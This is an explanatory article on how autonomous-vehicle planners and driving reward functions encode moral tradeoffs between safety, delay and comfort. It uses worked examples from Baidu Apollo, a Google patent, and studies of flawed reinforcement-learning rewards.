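# Cost functions and moral tradeoffs in autonomous-vehicle planning

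## How a self-driving car chooses its path, and where moral questions enter

A self-driving car's software steers, brakes and accelerates without a human driver. One part of that software, the planner, decides where the car will go over the next few seconds by comparing possible movements and picking the one with the best score. Engineers design the scoring for ordinary purposes, such as a smooth ride and a prompt arrival without hitting anything. But the scoring also determines how close the car passes to a cyclist and how much danger it imposes on people outside the car, who have not agreed to that risk. In November, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, counts more than half a million rides a week on surface streets.

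### One planning cycle

A self-driving car might come up behind a slow cyclist on a street with one lane in each direction. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) divides the work of such a car into sensing, planning and acting. It helps to treat prediction as a separate stage between sensing and planning.

Sensing turns the output of cameras and other sensors into a description of the scene, such as a cyclist 20 metres ahead near the kerb and a car approaching in the other lane. Prediction then estimates where each will be over the next few seconds. The estimate has to cover a range of possibilities, because the cyclist will probably ride straight on but might swing out around a pothole. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) simulates a planner that represents each road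 user's future position as a bell curve around a best guess. In the paper's worked examples, the planner predicts positions two seconds ahead.

The planning stage then chooses a trajectory, which is a path together with the speed at each point along it. Following the same curve around the cyclist at 20 km/h and at 30 km/h therefore counts as two different trajectories. Many planners generate a set of candidate trajectories and score each one, while others use an optimisation routine to search for the best one. The last stage, control, converts the chosen trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

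The car normally carries out only the beginning of its chosen trajectory. A fraction of a second later, it plans again using new sensor data. If the approaching car turns out to be faster than predicted, the planner can abandon the overtaking manoeuvre and drop back behind the cyclist. Overtaking is therefore a series of small decisions rather than a single one, and the planner can revise them until the car no longer has room to change course.

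### Costs, weights and constraints

A cost function is a formula that gives each candidate a number, and the planner takes the candidate with the lowest. Usually the formula adds up several terms, each multiplied by a weight that sets how much the term counts against the others. For the car behind the cyclist, a toy version might be

$$\text{cost} = w \times \text{risk} + \text{delay} + \text{time over the centre line}$$

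with the last two in seconds and *w* as the weight on risk. The following values are invented, and the unit of risk is arbitrary.

| Candidate | Risk | Delay (s) | Time over the centre line (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the cyclist | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Overtake with a wide gap | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Overtake with a narrow gap | 6 | 1 | 1 |

At *w* = 10 the three costs are 30, 26 and 62, so the car overtakes with a wide gap. On the same street, it stays behind the cyclist for any weight above 14 and squeezes past for any weight below 1. By setting *w* to 10, the designer has treated one unit of risk as equal to ten seconds of somebody's time.

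Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) simulated nearly this case in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*. A cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a rural road with a 30 km/h limit, no oncoming traffic and a line that forbids overtaking. The researchers scored four candidates (three overtaking manoeuvres with different gaps, and staying behind) for a policymaker who wants the car in its lane, a driver who wants to make progress, and a cyclist who wants space and dislikes having a car close behind for long. Their method selects the candidate with the highest score. Weighting the policymaker heavily kept the car behind the cyclist, while weighting the cyclist heavily produced the widest gap and weighting the driver heavily produced the narrowest. Small changes in the weights could abruptly switch the selected candidate.

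With equal weights, the trajectory with the narrowest gap scored highest, which looks odd when the cyclist's score carries a third of the weight. This is probably partly because each person's score is averaged over the whole trajectory. A brief close pass lowers the average only slightly, while a long spell of following lowers both the driver's score and the cyclist's. How a term is calculated can therefore matter as well as its weight. Suryana and colleagues' method scores candidate trajectories from another planner, so the result illustrates how weights behave and is not evidence of what any car on the road does.

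A designer can also set a hard constraint, which rules out a trajectory whatever its cost. Limits on how sharply the car can physically turn are typical examples. If the no-overtaking line is a hard constraint, the planner rejects every overtaking trajectory that crosses it. Where the lane is too narrow to pass the cyclist without crossing, the car follows the cyclist for as long as the line lasts. At 5 km/h, a kilometre takes twelve minutes, compared with two at the speed limit. Suryana and colleagues took their scenario from a real drive in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta stayed behind a cyclist on a no-overtaking road.

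Sometimes every candidate trajectory breaks at least one hard constraint, but the planner must still choose one because the car is moving. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, who worked at the self-driving company nuTonomy, therefore treated no outcome as infeasible in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Their scheme measures how badly a trajectory breaks each rule, so the car can still pick the least bad option when all of them are bad.

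### Rewards are costs with the sign reversed

Some driving systems learn by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out actions and a formula called the reward function scores the results. Training pushes the model to maximise that score. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) compares the vocabulary of several fields, and what motion planners call cost is reward multiplied by minus one. In the example above, the lowest of the three costs, 26, becomes the highest of the three rewards, −26, so the same trajectory still scores best.

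A conventional planner computes the cost of each candidate path while the car is driving, whereas a reward function shapes the model during training. The finished model may then drive without computing any reward, so there may be no line of code that specifies how the car trades a cyclist's safety against delay.

In either form, a single number has to combine many concerns. Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. They add that the weight each group of affected people deserves, from passengers to nearby residents, will differ from place to place. They found no research on how to measure whether a formula matches those people's interests.

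### Why the risk is never zero

Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. Where several collisions are possible, a planner can add up the products:

$$\text{risk} = \sum_i p_i \, h_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of collision *i* and $h_i$ its harm. Tolksdorf and colleagues use the same idea when they define risk as expected collision severity. Multiplying has a consequence that is easy to miss. A one-in-a-hundred chance of a harm of size 1 and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a harm of size 100 both come to 0.01, so a planner that looks only at risk has no preference between a likely scrape and a very unlikely death. Whether that is acceptable is already a moral question, and a designer who dislikes the answer has to change the harm scale or add another term.

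A designer cannot require a self-driving car to avoid all risk of an accident, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show in the paper that introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's formal rules for safe distances and responses. They call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow from it. When a car on a highway has other cars on every side, no action meets that standard, because one of the other cars could always steer into it. They write that forbidding this situation "amounts to staying in the parking lot", since any highway with more than two lanes will eventually produce it.

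The same is true on the quiet street, where a planner that assumed worst-case behavior from everyone could never overtake the cyclist, who might swerve, and could hardly drive past an oncoming car, which might cross the line. Staying behind the cyclist also carries risk, since a driver coming up from behind may not expect a car moving at 5 km/h. Every available trajectory puts someone at some risk, and the planner still has to rank the trajectories.

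### The trolley problem and its driving counterpart

Public argument about self-driving cars has often started from a more dramatic case, the runaway tram in Foot (1967), *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. The driver can only choose between two tracks, and will kill five workmen on one or a single workman on the other. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, retold the story with failed brakes and compared the driver to a surgeon who could save five patients by cutting up a healthy young man for his organs. Everyone Thomson asked thought that the driver may turn the trolley but the surgeon may not operate. The puzzle is why the two cases differ when both would trade one life for five.

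Foot answered that the driver must injure either one person or five, and so should injure only one. Someone in the surgeon's position, she argued, would injure one person to aid others, and the duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to aid. Thomson objected with the case of a bystander who can throw a switch. On Foot's account, he should leave the switch alone, because by doing nothing he kills nobody and merely lets five people die, but Thomson thought he may throw it.

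The counterpart on the road is the unavoidable-harm choice, where every available trajectory harms someone and the planner's choice decides whom. The match is imperfect because philosophers stipulate who will die in their cases, while a planner has only probabilities. Foot herself acknowledged that in real life the man on the narrow track might find a foothold and survive.

### Three separate questions

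Arguments about the ethics of self-driving cars tend to conflate three questions: how much risk is acceptable in exchange for mobility, who bears that risk, and whom to hit when a collision is certain. Answering one does not answer the others. For example, a fleet could cause very few injuries in total and still place most of the remaining risk on cyclists.

The question of how much total risk is acceptable comes up on every trip, in each weight that sets safety against delay. It also comes up for whole fleets, as when Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put human driving at about one fatality per million hours and assume that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer. They based that target on airbags and aviation standards. Anyone who thinks a car twice as safe as a human driver should already be on the road will reject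 it.

Who bears the risk depends on finer details of the trajectory. A narrow gap puts most of the risk on the cyclist, while a wider one moves some of it to the people in the oncoming car and the self-driving car's own passengers. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) notes that motion planning affects, at least implicitly, how risk is distributed among road users. A cost function that contains only total risk assigns the same cost to two trajectories with the same total, even if one of them endangers only the cyclist.

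Tolksdorf and colleagues compared two planners in 683 simulated traffic scenarios. The first minimised risk from its own car's point of view, while the second gave equal weight to the risk as other road users would see it. The second planner took on between 7.5 and 8.7 per cent more risk for its own car, and the risk to each of the others fell by between 8.4 and 22.3 per cent. The choice of whose risk to count changed the driving even when nobody was about to die. At one T-junction, the first planner turned left ahead of another vehicle, while the second stopped and let it go by. The simulated traffic did not react to the car, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain other road users were about the car's movements, so the percentages should not be applied to real streets.

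The unavoidable-harm choice is the choice of whom to hit. The Moral Machine, an online experiment about a car with failed brakes, asked the public to make it. A planner needs no special component for this choice. Its cost function ranks the candidate paths as usual, even when the best one is terrible, so designers who never considered the case have still built in some answer. Censi and colleagues did consider such a case, in which a car is moving too fast to stop for an obstacle in its lane and an oncoming vehicle fills the other lane. Their rules rank collisions for which the car would be at fault as worse than collisions that others cause, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. Another of their sample rules counts the kinetic energy that a crash would transfer to human bodies, regardless of who the people are. Under that rule, the car slows down as much as it can.

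### What outsiders can see

The cost functions of most commercial robotaxis are unpublished. Nobody outside Waymo can look up what weight its planner puts on a cyclist's risk, or whether a single such weight exists. The evidence has to come from open-source planners, papers by company engineers, patents, the benchmarks researchers use to score planners, and the behaviour of the cars in traffic. A patent may describe something the company never built, and observed behaviour is compatible with many different formulas. Censi and colleagues say that they use rulebooks on nuTonomy's cars, but also that their published examples illustrate the philosophy and are not the precise specification. Only open-source planners let anyone read the actual terms and weights, but the cars that run them mostly do not carry paying passengers.

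## Weighted cost terms in hand-built planners

Apollo is an open-source driving platform from the Chinese internet company Baidu. *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), written by Baidu engineers, gives the cost terms for a version of Apollo's planner that the company began putting on its cars in September 2017. By May 2018 those cars had driven about 68,000 km with it, on streets as crowded as Beijing's. Later releases handle obstacles differently, but this version's formulas are simple enough to follow term by term. The planner works out a path first and then a speed along that path, and it uses the speeds from its previous plan to estimate where the car will meet slow or oncoming traffic.

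### The path step

The planner locates everything by two distances: *s*, how far along the lane something is, and *l*, how far it lies to the side of a reference line. A path is then a function *l* = *f*(*s*). Ahead of the car, the planner lays out rows of sample points across the road and joins points in neighbouring rows with smooth curves. This lattice reaches at least 200 metres or eight seconds ahead. Each curve receives a cost with three parts:

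$$C_{total} = C_{smooth} + C_{obs} + C_{guidance}$$

The smoothness part is

$$C_{smooth} = \int \left[\, w_1 f'(s)^2 + w_2 f''(s)^2 + w_3 f'''(s)^2 \,\right] ds$$

where *f*′ reflects the angle between the car and the lane, *f*″ how sharply the path bends, and *f*‴ how quickly the bend changes. Because of the squares, a swerve twice as sharp costs four times as much.

The obstacle part depends on the distance *d* between a box drawn round the car and a box drawn round the obstacle:

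$$C_{obs}(d) = \begin{cases} K & \text{if } d < d_c \\ h(d - d_c) & \text{if } d \text{ lies between } d_c \text{ and } d_n \\ 0 & \text{if } d > d_n \end{cases}$$

An obstacle farther away than $d_n$ adds no cost. Inside that range, the cost follows a function *h* that rises as the gap shrinks, and inside a safety buffer $d_c$ it jumps to a collision cost *K*, which is large enough to mark the path as infeasible. Fan and colleagues let $d_n$ vary with the scenario. Otherwise, the published formula does not depend on what the obstacle is, so a cyclist and a parked van at the same distance add the same cost.

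The guidance part penalises distance from *g*(*s*), the path the car would take on an empty road, which is usually the centre of the lane:

$$C_{guidance} = \int (f(s) - g(s))^2 ds$$

Points outside the road carry a further high penalty.

The planner now has to find the lowest-cost path through the lattice. With six rows of seven points (invented numbers), there are 7⁶ = 117,649 possible paths, too many to score one by one several times a second. Dynamic programming keeps only the lowest-cost route from the car to each point, since any continuation from that point would add the same cost to every route reaching it. The planner then has to score only 252 curves. This works because the cost of a path is the sum of the costs of its pieces. Such sums are quick to minimise, which is probably one reason to add costs up.

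The lowest-cost path determines which side of each obstacle the car passes on, but the grid limits the path's quality, so the car may pass on a sensible side and still leave a poor gap. More sample points would help but would take more computing time. Fan and colleagues report that the planner takes under 100 milliseconds on average. However, in *Control of Automated Driving in Motion Planning*, a master's thesis that builds on the Apollo design, Li (2022) considers the search sometimes too slow for real-time driving.

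A second optimiser smooths the rough path inside a "tunnel" of free space whose edges are hard constraints. Its cost function has the three smoothness terms and a fourth that penalises straying from the rough path, but no obstacle term. If the fourth term has a low weight, the smoothed path can pass closer to a cyclist than the path the search found, as far as the tunnel's edge.

### The speed step

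With the path fixed, the planner draws a graph of distance along it against time. A car that will cut in 40 metres ahead two seconds from now occupies a patch of this graph, and the speed profile has to pass below the patch (arriving later) or above it (getting past first). Dynamic programming again finds a rough answer, this time by minimising

$$C_{total}(S) = w_1\int \phi(S' - V_{ref})\,dt + w_2\int (S'')^2 dt + w_3\int (S''')^2 dt + w_4\, C_{obs}(S)$$

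with its own set of weights. *S* is the distance travelled, so *S*′ is speed, *S*″ acceleration and *S*‴ jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The reference speed $V_{ref}$ comes from speed limits, bends and other traffic rules, and the function *φ* can punish driving too fast differently from driving too slowly. The passengers' time enters the calculation here. A car stuck behind a slow cyclist incurs the first term for every second it waits.

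A smoothing stage then applies hard limits on speed, acceleration and jerk and forbids reversing. The new speeds can make the planned path out of date. In Fan and colleagues' example, the car and an oncoming obstacle are both moving at 10 metres per second and would meet 40 metres ahead. The planner has the car move over at that point and slow to 5 metres per second for the encounter. At the lower speed, they would meet only 30 metres ahead, so the planner has the car move over there instead and lets it speed up again afterwards.

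### What later releases use

Apollo's *Class Architecture and Overview* places the EM planner in release 2.0. A newer path step then changed the treatment of obstacles. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Vehicle Path Planning Using Quadratic Optimization for Baidu Apollo Open Platform*, first compute a corridor between the obstacles and the road edges, with a lower and an upper limit on *l* at every *s*. An optimiser then minimises

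$$w_l\int l^2 ds + w_{l'}\int (l')^2 ds + w_{l''}\int (l'')^2 ds + w_{l'''}\int (l''')^2 ds + w_{obs}\int \left(l - \tfrac{l_{min}+l_{max}}{2}\right)^2 ds$$

on the condition that the path never leaves the corridor. The last term, which they describe as optional, pulls the car towards the middle of the free space. The corridor accounts for stationary and slow obstacles, and the speed step deals with faster ones. The method appears in the documentation for Apollo 6.0, Apollo's *分段加加速度路径优化* ("piecewise-jerk path optimisation").

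Apollo 10.0 came out in late 2024 (Gopal, 2024). *Release 11.0* followed, with a focus on delivery vehicles, street sweepers, security patrols and campus shuttles. Its notes list an upgrade to planning but give no formulas, so it is unclear from them whether Apollo still uses the corridor method unchanged.

Autoware, another open-source driving system, has begun to add learned planners. According to Autoware's *Architecture 2.0*, version 2.0.0 still uses a rule-based planner by default, but users can select a learned one, the Diffusion Planner, at launch. The intended design runs several planners side by side. Autoware's *Detailed architectural interface* describes a safety gate that removes any candidate plan that fails a check on the vehicle's limits, uncrossable map boundaries, traffic lights or crosswalks. A ranking stage then scores the remaining plans. Both stages exist as code, but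 version 2.0.0 does not launch them.

### Hard constraints compared with costs

Engineers have long differed on whether to write obstacles into a planner's constraints or add them to its cost. Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019) review planners of both kinds in *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, and Apollo has used both approaches.

| Condition | EM planner | Corridor method |
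|---|---|---|
| Hitting an obstacle | Large cost in the search, hard limit in smoothing | Hard limit |
| Passing close without touching | Cost | Optional cost |
| Leaving the road | High cost in the search | Hard limit |
| Traffic rules | Hard limit | Hard limit on which lanes the car may use |
| The car's physical limits | Hard limit | Hard limit, approximated |
| Comfort | Cost | Cost |

However large the collision cost is, a planner can still choose a path that includes it if every alternative has a higher total cost. If the collision cost were 1,000 and the penalty for leaving the road were 1,500 (again, invented numbers), the planner would hit an obstacle when the only way to miss it was to drive onto an empty verge. Fan and colleagues intend the collision cost to work like a prohibition, but it does so only while it outweighs everything else in the formula, and they give no value for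 it or for the road penalty.

A hard constraint removes that danger. In the corridor method, the planner cannot choose a path through a cyclist, however comfortable the ride would be. But the constraint treats all paths inside the corridor alike. If a cyclist near the kerb pushes the corridor's edge past the centre of the lane, and the designer leaves out the optional clearance term, the remaining terms pull the car back towards the centre. The planner then chooses a path along the corridor's edge, about as close to the cyclist as the constraint permits. The choice of safety margin therefore matters a great deal. Adding the clearance term helps, but it steers the car towards the middle of the gap whether the other side is a wall or a second cyclist.

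When constraints conflict and leave no path, a fallback such as emergency braking has to take over. Even when a path exists, strict constraints limit how freely the car can move. Fan and colleagues call this "safety vs. passability" and give the example of a car that abandons a lane change whenever a vehicle is behind it in the next lane. The rule is safe, but in heavy traffic the car might hardly ever change lanes.

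Some of the most consequential choices come before any optimisation. Zhang and colleagues use a decision tree to determine whether the car may borrow the neighbouring or oncoming lane to get round an obstruction. If it may not, the planner never computes a cost for a wide pass around a cyclist, so changing the weights cannot make the car choose one.

### A weight as an exchange rate

The example below uses the cyclist from the quiet street to show how terms like Apollo's interact. It adds the obstacle, lane-deviation and delay costs together, whereas Apollo spreads them over its path and speed steps. The numbers are invented. The weights on lane deviation and delay are 1, and *w* is the weight on the obstacle cost.

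| Candidate | Obstacle | Lane deviation | Delay | Total, *w* = 4 | Total, *w* = 10 | Total, *w* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the cyclist | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | **6** |
| Close pass | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | **3.5** | 6.5 | 16.5 |
| Wide pass | 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 3.8 | **5** | 9 |

The car passes close to the cyclist at a weight of 4, passes with more room at 10, and waits at 30. Its behavior changes at exactly 5 and 15. A designer who raises the weight from 6 to 14 sees no change in this scene, but raising it from 14 to 16 makes the car wait instead of overtaking.

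The cyclist's safety also depends on weights that seem unrelated to cyclists. At an obstacle weight of 6, the planner chooses the wide pass, which has a total of 4.2. If an engineer doubles the weight on lane deviation, perhaps because passengers dislike a car that wanders, the wide pass rises to 6.2 and the planner chooses the close pass, which has a total of 5. The car now passes nearer to the cyclist, although nobody has changed the obstacle term.

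Only the ratios between weights matter, since doubling all of them leaves the choice unchanged. When a car plans a path around a cyclist, the obstacle cost mostly represents danger to the cyclist, while the people in the car bear the delay. The ratio between the weights on these two costs therefore determines how much delay the planner accepts to make the cyclist safer, whether or not the person who set the weights thought of it that way.

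### Google's table of risks

Apollo's obstacle cost uses distance as a proxy for danger. A Google patent filed in 2012 and granted in 2014, *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2014), describes a way to measure danger directly. In one example, a self-driving car has stopped behind a large truck and cannot see the traffic light properly. Moving into the left-hand lane would give it a better view. To decide whether to move, the car multiplies the probability of each bad event by a "risk magnitude" for its severity and adds up the results.

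| Bad event | Risk magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The camera loses information from its current position | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Another sensor loses information | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
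| The move interferes with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% or 0% | 50 or 0 |

The risk cost of changing lanes is 8 if the car has no right turn planned and 58 if it has. Full knowledge of the light is worth 100, and changing lanes would raise the chance of reading it correctly from 60 to 90 per cent, a gain of 30. Without a planned turn, the score is 30 − 8 = 22, which is above the example's threshold of 10, so the car changes lanes. With a planned turn, the score is 30 − 58 = −28, so the car stays in its lane.

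The table's weights make striking one pedestrian count as much as 2,000 awkward right turns, or five collisions with an oncoming vehicle. If the other entries stay the same and no turn is planned, the car will change lanes to get a better view of a traffic light whenever the chance of hitting a pedestrian is below 0.013 per cent, or about one in 7,700. Most people would probably find that limit shockingly high for a better view.

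Teller and Lombrozo say that the details of the scenario are illustrative, so the table should not be read as Google's considered weighting of harm to a pedestrian. Elsewhere in the patent, they give a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting a pedestrian in the lane nearest the kerb and a 0.07 per cent chance in the lane nearest the middle. At a magnitude of 100,000, those chances would produce costs of 100 and 70, enough to outweigh every other entry in the table, so the figures do not look like calibrated estimates. Teller and Lombrozo also describe a variant that compares the risk of moving with the risk of staying.

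Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, received another patent in August 2022 with the same inventors and the same title, *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2022). The company evidently thought the idea worth protecting, but neither patent is evidence that any car on the road has used these numbers or this method.

### Information lost in the total

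The terms of a weighted sum often have different units. In Apollo's path formula, with distances in metres, the guidance term is in cubic metres and the first smoothness term is in metres. A weight therefore has to convert units as well as express a priority, so equal weights do not mean equal importance. If an engineer switched the software from metres to centimetres without changing the weights, the guidance term would grow a millionfold and the first smoothness term a hundredfold, and the car would drive differently even though the intended priorities were the same.

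A sum also lets many small comforts outweigh a rare harm. Suppose each car in a fleet can make a ride slightly smoother, a benefit worth 2 units, by accepting a one-in-100,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian. At the patent's magnitude of 100,000, the risk counts as 1 unit, so the planner chooses the smoother ride every time. Over half a million rides, the fleet would hit five pedestrians on average. The planner never calculates this total because it compares only the candidate trajectories for each decision.

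Raising the magnitude to 300,000 would reverse the decision, but a one-in-a-million chance would then add only 0.3 to the total cost and be accepted again. With any finite magnitude, comfort outweighs the risk once its probability is small enough. This is not obviously wrong, since people who drive to the beach put everyone they pass at a small risk for their own enjoyment. Designers who reject this trade can cap the risk with a hard constraint, or use ranked rules, in which comfort matters only when choosing between equally safe trajectories.

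A planner's total cost does not show who bears the risk unless the designer gives each road user a separate risk cost. It also does not show who set the weights or why. Fan and colleagues print their weights as symbols without values and present the framework as easy to tune. Teller and Lombrozo suggest that a collision with a police car or an ambulance might deserve a higher magnitude than one with another vehicle, but give no reason. Auditors of reward functions can work out the tradeoffs that published numbers imply, but they cannot tell from a number alone whether a safety team derived it from injury data or an engineer raised it to stop the car from wobbling.

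## Rewards and scores for learned driving models

A neural network can drive even if no one wrote a cost term for the gap it leaves beside a cyclist. The size of that gap then depends on how its developers trained and selected the network. The tradeoff between safety and delay can come from the human driving that the network copied, the reward it trained on, or the score its developers used to choose among finished models.

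### Copying human drivers

Imitation learning trains a network to reproduce recorded human trajectories. A simple version minimises

$$L = \sum_t \lVert \hat{x}_t - x_t \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{x}_t$ is the planned position at time *t* and $x_t$ is where the human driver was. Nothing in the formula refers to risk or delay. If the recorded drivers usually left a metre beside cyclists, the network learns to leave about a metre. The formula also ignores the direction of an error, so a path half a metre nearer the cyclist than the human's costs the same as one half a metre farther away.

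A planner can also match human plans closely and still drive worse than a simple rule-based one. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) introduced nuPlan, a benchmark from the self-driving company Motional with 1,282 hours of driving in four cities. One imitation planner scored 0.90 out of 1 when the test compared its plans with human ones, but 0.68 when it had to drive in simulation. Small errors lead the imitator into situations that are missing from its training data. A rule-based planner, which follows the lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, scored 0.30 on the first test and 0.73 on the second. Local driving habits also affect the results. After training only on Las Vegas, the imitator scored 0.91 for matching human plans there and 0.28 in Singapore, where traffic keeps left.

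Learned driving systems often still have a hand-written tradeoff as their final step. In nuPlan's first public competition, the leading entries combined learned models with hand-written parts. The entry that drove best in simulation was mostly rule-based. It generated a few trajectories and chose among them with a heuristic covering collisions, drivable areas, traffic law and comfort. Other teams added collision checks to a learned planner's output, and RSS can also be used for this.

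### Nineteen reward functions

In reinforcement learning, someone usually has to write the tradeoff into a reward function. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving and studied ten of them closely, writing to their authors for missing details. They devised eight "sanity checks" for reward functions. Failing any of the first four means the reward function is faulty, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

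| Check | Sign of trouble | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19, and arguably 2 more |
| Preference order | A plainly worse drive earns more | 7 of the 9 testable rewards |
| Indifference point | Driving pays even at an unacceptable crash rate | All 9 testable rewards |
| Loopholes | The trained model earns reward through unwanted behaviour | No catastrophic case; one racing car stuck to the middle of the track |
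| Missing outcomes | Nothing in the reward covers, say, passenger comfort | No count |
| Double counting | Two terms penalise the same damage | No count |
| Trial and error | Designers adjust the reward until the model drives well | All 8 papers whose authors explained their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits details needed to reproduce the task | 9 of the 10 studied closely |

Reward shaping means adding hints about how to drive, such as a penalty for changing lanes. A hint can backfire, because that penalty also makes the car less likely to move over for a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

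To check how the ten reward functions rank outcomes, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nine of the functions contained enough detail for the comparison, and seven of those nine gave the car that crashes the higher total.

According to Knox and colleagues, the reward in the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator, gives the car one point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for the worst possible collision damage. On a one-kilometre trip, a car that wrecks itself halfway would therefore score about 500 points more than a car that stayed parked.

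A 2018 system called CIRL had much larger penalties of 100 points for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian and 50 for hitting anything else, such as a tree. But it also added the car's speed in km/h to its score every tenth of a second, so driving at 20 km/h for half a second gained 100 points, as much as the car lost by hitting a pedestrian. The penalty for overlapping the pavement was also 100 points, even if no one was standing there.

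### The indifference point

A reward can rank a crash below staying parked and still penalise it far too lightly. To measure this, Knox and colleagues treat setting off as a gamble. With probability *p* the trip succeeds, and otherwise the car crashes halfway. If *G* is the total reward for each drive, the indifference point is the *p* at which the gamble is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

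$$G_{idle} = p\,G_{success} + (1-p)\,G_{crash}$$

Solving for *p* gives

$$p = \frac{G_{idle} - G_{crash}}{G_{success} - G_{crash}}$$

Suppose a successful trip is worth 10, idling 0 and a trip that ends in a crash −100. Driving and idling then have the same expected reward when the probability of success, *p*, is 10/11, or ten successful trips for every crash. If each trip is 10 km long and the crash happens halfway through one, the car covers 100 + 5 = 105 km per crash. Under this reward, driving is therefore better than idling as long as the car crashes less than once per 105 km.

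In general, the distance per crash is

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{trip length}$$

In this example, the formula gives a distance in kilometres equal to the size of the crash penalty plus five. A designer who wants no more than one crash per million kilometres therefore needs a penalty of 999,995, roughly ten thousand times the original.

One of the two rewards that ranked the crash below parking came from a paper on crossing intersections with blocked views. It gave +1 for crossing and −10 for a collision, with a small penalty for time. Without the time penalty, a car that crashed once for every ten successful crossings would score the same as one that stayed parked. With it, driving is worthwhile at an even higher crash rate, because a waiting car loses points too.

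For a human comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often drunk teenagers crash by taking the rate of police-reported crashes among American drivers aged 16 and 17, the highest of any age group, and multiplying it by 37. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as this estimate would be acceptable.

These were research systems, so the result is not evidence about any robotaxi. One of the nine was for a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge it by road standards. They also added up rewards without discounting, whereas nearly all the papers gave later rewards less weight during training. A trained model might therefore behave differently from what the totals suggest.

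Small crash penalties also have a practical advantage. A model that crashes constantly early in training may learn from a huge penalty never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. This seems a good solution, although somebody still has to decide the true value.

### What later rewards changed

Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found many of the same problems. The simplest safety term was still a flat collision penalty, which is the same for a low-speed scrape as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Most of the reviewed papers simply added their terms together, while others used weights, often tuned by hand. Many left out comfort. The only method the review found for validating a reward was Knox and colleagues' list of manual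 checks.

Some rewards penalize certain crashes more than others. One formula in the review sets the penalty at $x(v^2 + 0.5)$, where *v* is the car's speed in metres per second. The penalty for a collision at 10 m/s is then about 22 times that for one at 2 m/s. Other rewards vary the penalty with whom or what the car hits.

Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a collision penalty with a continuous penalty for risky driving, such as a short time to collision (the time until impact if nobody changes course). Knox and colleagues would probably call the second penalty reward shaping, since they classify a bonus for keeping away from other vehicles that way. Their objection to reward shaping is weaker here. Exposing a cyclist to danger is arguably a harm in itself, even without a collision, so a term that measures danger well also measures an outcome. If the term measures danger poorly,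 the car could still create risks that go unpenalized.

### Pricing a crash in money

Knox and colleagues propose expressing every outcome in money, so that the terms share a unit and a designer can add them without weights. The reward would then be the expected change in net profit across everyone the drive affects, including people outside the car.

Governments already put a price on preventing deaths. The US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life was $11.6 million in 2020. This figure prices small changes in risk, not the life of a known person. If 100,000 people will pay $116 each, on average, to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of death, they will together pay $11.6 million to prevent one expected death.

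The price lets us calculate when the planner should overtake the cyclist. On a road with a 30 km/h limit, following a cyclist who rides at 15 km/h for a kilometre delays the passenger by two minutes. If an hour of the passenger's time is worth $20 (an invented figure), the delay costs about $0.67. Counting only deaths and delay, the planner should overtake if doing so adds less than a one-in-17.4-million chance of killing the cyclist. With four passengers, the limit rises to one in 4.35 million, although nothing about the cyclist has changed. Some people will think that four people's time should count for more than one person's. Others will object that the passengers save time by endangering someone who gets nothing in return.

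Scoring better than a parked car, in money or in points, is only a minimum standard, because a passenger may have other ways to travel. Suppose a 10 km trip is worth $20 and the only cost is the risk of a fatal crash. By the indifference formula, the trip is worth taking in any car that kills less than once per 5.8 million km. Human drivers kill about once per million hours, according to the RSS paper's estimate quoted earlier, which is once per 50 million km at an average of 50 km/h. A car more than eight times as deadly as a human driver would therefore be acceptable, because the formula compares the trip with no trip at all. A passenger who could take an ordinary taxi needs a stricter comparison, with the taxi.

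Other outcomes are harder to score. Breaking a traffic law can lead to a fine, lost time or prison, and it also takes up police and court resources. Even progress is hard to score. A service that always drops passengers off halfway and one that cancels half its trips make the same average progress, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second.

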